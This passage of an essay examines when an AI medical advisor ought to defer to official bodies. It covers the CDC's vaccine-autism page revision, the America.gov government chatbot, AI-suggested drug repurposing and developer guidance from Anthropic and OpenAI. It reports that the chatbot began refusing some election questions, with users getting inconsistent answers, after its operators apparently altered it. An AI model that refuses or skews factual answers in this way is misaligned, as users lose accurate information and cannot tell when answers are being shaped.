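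Authorities can also change their position under political pressure, as a recent dispute about vaccines shows, although vaccines are proven treatments. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) used to state on its website that studies had shown no connection between vaccines and autism, according to Axios (2025). In November 2025 the agency replaced this with a statement that "studies have not ruled out the possibility that infant vaccines cause autism", as quoted in Slashdot's *CDC Changes Webpage To Say Vaccines May Cause Autism, Revising Prior Language*. Fortune (2025) reported that the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., personally directed the change. His department's spokesman said the new text reflected "gold standard, evidence-based science". The heading "Vaccines do not cause autism" stayed on the page with an asterisk because of an agreement with Senator Bill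 Cassidy, a doctor who chairs the health committee.

Experts interviewed for Scientific American's *CDC Vaccine Website Promotes Antiscience Claims of Autism Ties* condemned the revision. Sean O'Leary of the American Academy of Pediatrics called it "madness" and said people could no longer trust health information from their government. Cassidy and the leading autism organisations also contradicted the page, according to KFF Health News. PBS's *12 ways RFK Jr. has undercut vaccine confidence as health secretary* reports that some states are working together to make their own vaccine recommendations.

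An advisor can't defer to all of these people, but it can check whether the evidence changed or only the people in charge. By November, Kennedy had replaced every member of a federal vaccine advisory committee and had fired the CDC's director, less than a month into her tenure, after they clashed over vaccine policy. The usual reason to trust the CDC is that many specialists there weigh the evidence and can object to a bad conclusion. That reason is much weaker when a politician decides the conclusion.

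The wording of the new text is another warning sign. No study can rule out every possible effect, so anyone could truthfully write the same sentence about infant vaccines and left-handedness. The advisor should tell a parent who asks that the CDC changed its page, who ordered the change, and that paediatricians and autism researchers reject the suggested link. It shouldn't conclude that everything the CDC publishes is now unreliable, since the agency's outbreak case counts, for example, may be as good as ever.

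### The America.gov test

On 29 September 2026 the White House launched America.gov, a chatbot advertised as giving "simple answers only from official government sources". It is close to a real example of strict deference. Legum (2026) reports in *Watch Trump's new chatbot debunk his lies* that Google's Gemini and SpaceXAI's Grok helped develop it.

In *I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions*, Céline Gounder (2026), an infectious disease specialist who reports for CBS News, reports that the chatbot answered some of her questions about autism, vaccines and other health topics correctly and others incorrectly. One doctor's 37 questions, asked within about a day of the launch, can show what kinds of mistakes the chatbot makes but not how often ordinary users will encounter them.

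The design of the America.gov chatbot matters more than its score. Its health answers cite agencies that Kennedy runs. On launch day, Kennedy said that AI can give patients a second opinion "much better informed than any doctor in the country", and that officials who tell Americans to defer to experts will never dominate them again. But someone who doubts the CDC and asks the chatbot for a second opinion may get the CDC's opinion again. The CDC's page of November 2025 also had a heading that denied any link between vaccines and autism, above text that called this denial unsupported. An instruction to follow official sources doesn't settle which of the two a chatbot should repeat.

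The government, or someone working for it, also changed the chatbot's answers. At first the chatbot contradicted President Trump's false claim that he won the 2020 election. It then stopped answering some political questions but still debunked other Trump claims, according to The Straits Times' *US government’s new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026). Legum dates the change to hours after the launch. Lotz (2026) found in *Ask Trump's AI chatbot who won in 2020* that some users got answers and others got refusals.

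These reports concern elections, and they don't show that anyone altered the health answers. But whoever runs an advisor could do the same to an answer about a drug, and a private company with a product to sell might also be tempted. A user can't detect this from one conversation, but outsiders could by asking the same questions every week and publishing the answers.

### When an AI is ahead of the guidelines

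An advisor may also suggest a treatment that no authority has considered. In February 2025, researchers at the University of Pennsylvania described a patient with idiopathic multicentric Castleman disease, a rare disorder in which the immune system attacks the organs. Standard treatments had failed, and the patient was about to enter hospice care. An AI system had scored about 4,000 existing drugs against the disease and ranked adalimumab, an arthritis drug, first. The patient took it and had been in remission for almost two years when the researchers published the case.

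The New York Times reported another case the next month. Joseph Coates, a 37-year-old with a rare blood disorder called POEMS syndrome, was too ill for a stem cell transplant, and his doctors expected him to die. His girlfriend wrote to David Fajgenbaum, a doctor who looks for new uses for old drugs. Fajgenbaum suggested a combination of chemotherapy, immunotherapy and steroids that came from an AI model and that nobody had tested for the disorder. Coates began to respond within a week, was well enough for a transplant after four months, and went into remission.

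Both patients would probably have died if their doctors had waited for a guideline. It is reasonable to think the drugs helped, since people this ill rarely recover on their own. Coates's lasting remission may be due in large part to his transplant, but he couldn't have had the transplant without first getting better.

The cases don't show how often such proposals work. When a patient recovers on an AI's suggestion, a doctor can publish a paper and a journalist can write a story, but if the patient dies as expected, there may be no paper or story. If the true success rate is 5% and doctors try such proposals on 100 dying patients, there is a 99% chance that at least one recovers, and readers may hear only about the recoveries. Published cases also leave out patients who died before they could get the drug and AI suggestions that a specialist sensibly rejected.

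Doctors could fix much of this by registering each proposal before treatment starts, with the patient's condition and what would count as success. If a register listed 100 proposals, 60 treatments and four remissions, an advisor could tell the next patient that about one in 15 treated patients went into remission. Until such a register exists, the advisor should start from the usual success rates for untested uses, which are low, and adjust them for what it knows about the drug and the patient. In the Castleman case, the researchers also found signs that the immune signal that adalimumab blocks was unusually active in patients with severe disease, which is better support than a high rank on a list of thousands.

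In both cases the AI was ahead of the guidelines but did not contradict them. An advisor needs much stronger evidence to propose a drug that a panel has considered and rejected, because the panel may have read a failed trial that the advisor missed. Suppose the advisor finds an old blood-pressure pill that might act on a mutation in the woman's tumour. It should take the idea to her oncologist as something to check, along with any trials it found and its estimate of the odds. The oncologist may be able to prescribe the pill off-label, but may also know that her blood pressure is now too low to take it safely.

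### What developers tell their models

*Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic's published principles for its Claude models, rejects strict deference to experts and official bodies, both in what Claude believes and in what it says. It tells Claude to match its confidence to the evidence, even when a government or scientific body has officially taken a different view, and to "disagree with experts when it has good reason to". It also counts deliberately vague answers that avoid controversy as a failure of honesty.

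Anthropic wants Claude to respect people's choices about their own lives. If someone plans something legal but very dangerous, Claude can express concern, but "this is the person's decision to make". Claude can also carry out a request while openly disagreeing with it, as the advisor does for the doctor in the outbreak ward. Anthropic also wants Claude to avoid giving poor answers to medical questions "out of excessive caution".

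Anthropic also wants Claude to be wary of promoting its own views, because Claude talks to so many people that doing so could make them all think alike. Claude should instead help people weigh the evidence themselves. Anthropic asks it to imagine 1,000 users sending the same message and to choose the best reply for all of them. For the ministry's pill, that means considering the users who would take a double dose as well as the careful ones.

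OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec. *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains its "chain of command", which determines whose instructions apply when those of OpenAI, developers and users conflict. The October 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025) suggests ways to limit the damage from a model's mistakes, including expressing uncertainty and giving users "the information they need to make their own informed decisions". OpenAI updated the document again on 18 August 2026, according to its *Model Release Notes* (2026). The update clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises and added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". Both changes are relevant to unproven treatments, since a user may well ask how much of the pill to take "now that we know it works".

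OpenAI's February 2025 Model Spec also included a rule closer to medicine, "Provide information without giving regulated advice," according to the blogger thezvi's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*. Under such a rule, an advisor could tell the woman about the trial, the odds and the liver damage, but might not be allowed to recommend anything. When rumours spread in late 2025 that ChatGPT would no longer discuss medical questions, OpenAI denied that anything had changed, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT’s behavior on medical and legal topics stays the same*. OpenAI's head of medical AI, Karan Singhal, said that ChatGPT had never been a substitute for professional advice but could help people understand medical topics.

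In November 2026 OpenAI began offering developers healthcare versions of its models that can search a dedicated index of medical evidence and cite what they find, according to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026). This should make it easier for doctors to check a disagreement. It also gives a lot of influence to whoever decides what goes into the index. An index that admitted every published trial in early 2021 would have included a fraudulent one on ivermectin.

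Anthropic is more explicit than OpenAI about disagreeing with authorities, while OpenAI's rules put more weight on whose instructions apply and on leaving the decision to the user. But Anthropic also lets businesses that build on Claude restrict what it discusses. A hospital could tell it to discuss only approved treatments, though having the authority to give that instruction doesn't make the hospital right about a drug. Under such an instruction, Claude should still tell the woman that there is something it can't help with, so that she can ask elsewhere, and the hospital may not make it give her false information that endangers her health.

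### Three positions

An advisor that deferred strictly would give only the official position. Its answers would be predictable, and a hopeful user couldn't talk it into endorsing herbs for a curable lymphoma. Strict deference is probably the right policy for a weak model, or for questions where the official evidence is overwhelming and a wrong dissent could do great harm, such as whether a child with diabetes needs insulin. It fails when authorities are silent, contradict each other or answer to a politician, which is often the case when people ask about unproven treatments.

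At the other extreme, an advisor could follow its own reading of the evidence regardless of who disagrees. In March 2020 this policy could have saved some patients on ventilators, if their doctors had listened. In early 2021 it could have led the advisor to recommend ivermectin based on unreliable trials. WHO advised at the end of March 2021 that doctors should use the drug only in trials, and WHO was right. An advisor can follow only the evidence it has found and believed, and an official position is itself evidence because it may reflect unpublished data or doubts. This policy will become more attractive as models improve, but an advisor would need a record of being right when it disagreed with official bodies before anyone should rely on it.

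The third position is to defer by default and disclose any disagreement that matters. A doctor with a ventilated patient in March 2020 could have heard:

"WHO advises against routine steroids for COVID-19 outside trials. But in a Spanish randomised trial of patients with severe lung failure from other causes, 21% died on dexamethasone and 36% without it. An intensive care group also weakly recommends steroids for patients like yours. I lean towards giving dexamethasone. I suggest checking with a senior colleague, and enrolling the patient in a trial if one is open."

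One objection is that this is deference in name only, because once the advisor has told the doctor what it thinks, the doctor may just do that, and so may thousands of others. This is a real problem, and it is worse when the user is a frightened patient with no colleague to ask. The advisor can reduce it by speaking up only when the disagreement could change the decision, and by giving the official reasons as fully as its own. It can avoid recommending one thing while believing another by reporting the official position as the official position and never claiming to share it. Where it has no particular reason to trust its own estimate over the official one, it should move most of the way towards the official view, which leaves little disagreement to disclose.

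Deferring by default while disclosing disagreement is the best of the three approaches for current advisors, because it keeps most of the protection that official bodies offer and gives doctors a chance to catch those bodies' mistakes. It is harder for a model than the other two, since the model has to judge when its disagreement is worth mentioning. Companies should test that judgment on past disputes, using only the evidence available at the time, and include cases where the official bodies turned out to be right.

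The ministry has the authority to recommend the pill anyway, and it may do so, perhaps because a neighbouring country has. The advisor should say plainly that it thinks this is a mistake and that the trial will suffer. It can still help write a leaflet explaining that nobody has shown the pill to work, warning people with heart problems, and telling readers how to join the trial. If an official wants the leaflet to say that the pill is proven, the advisor should refuse to write it, because readers would never know that the advisor disagreed.
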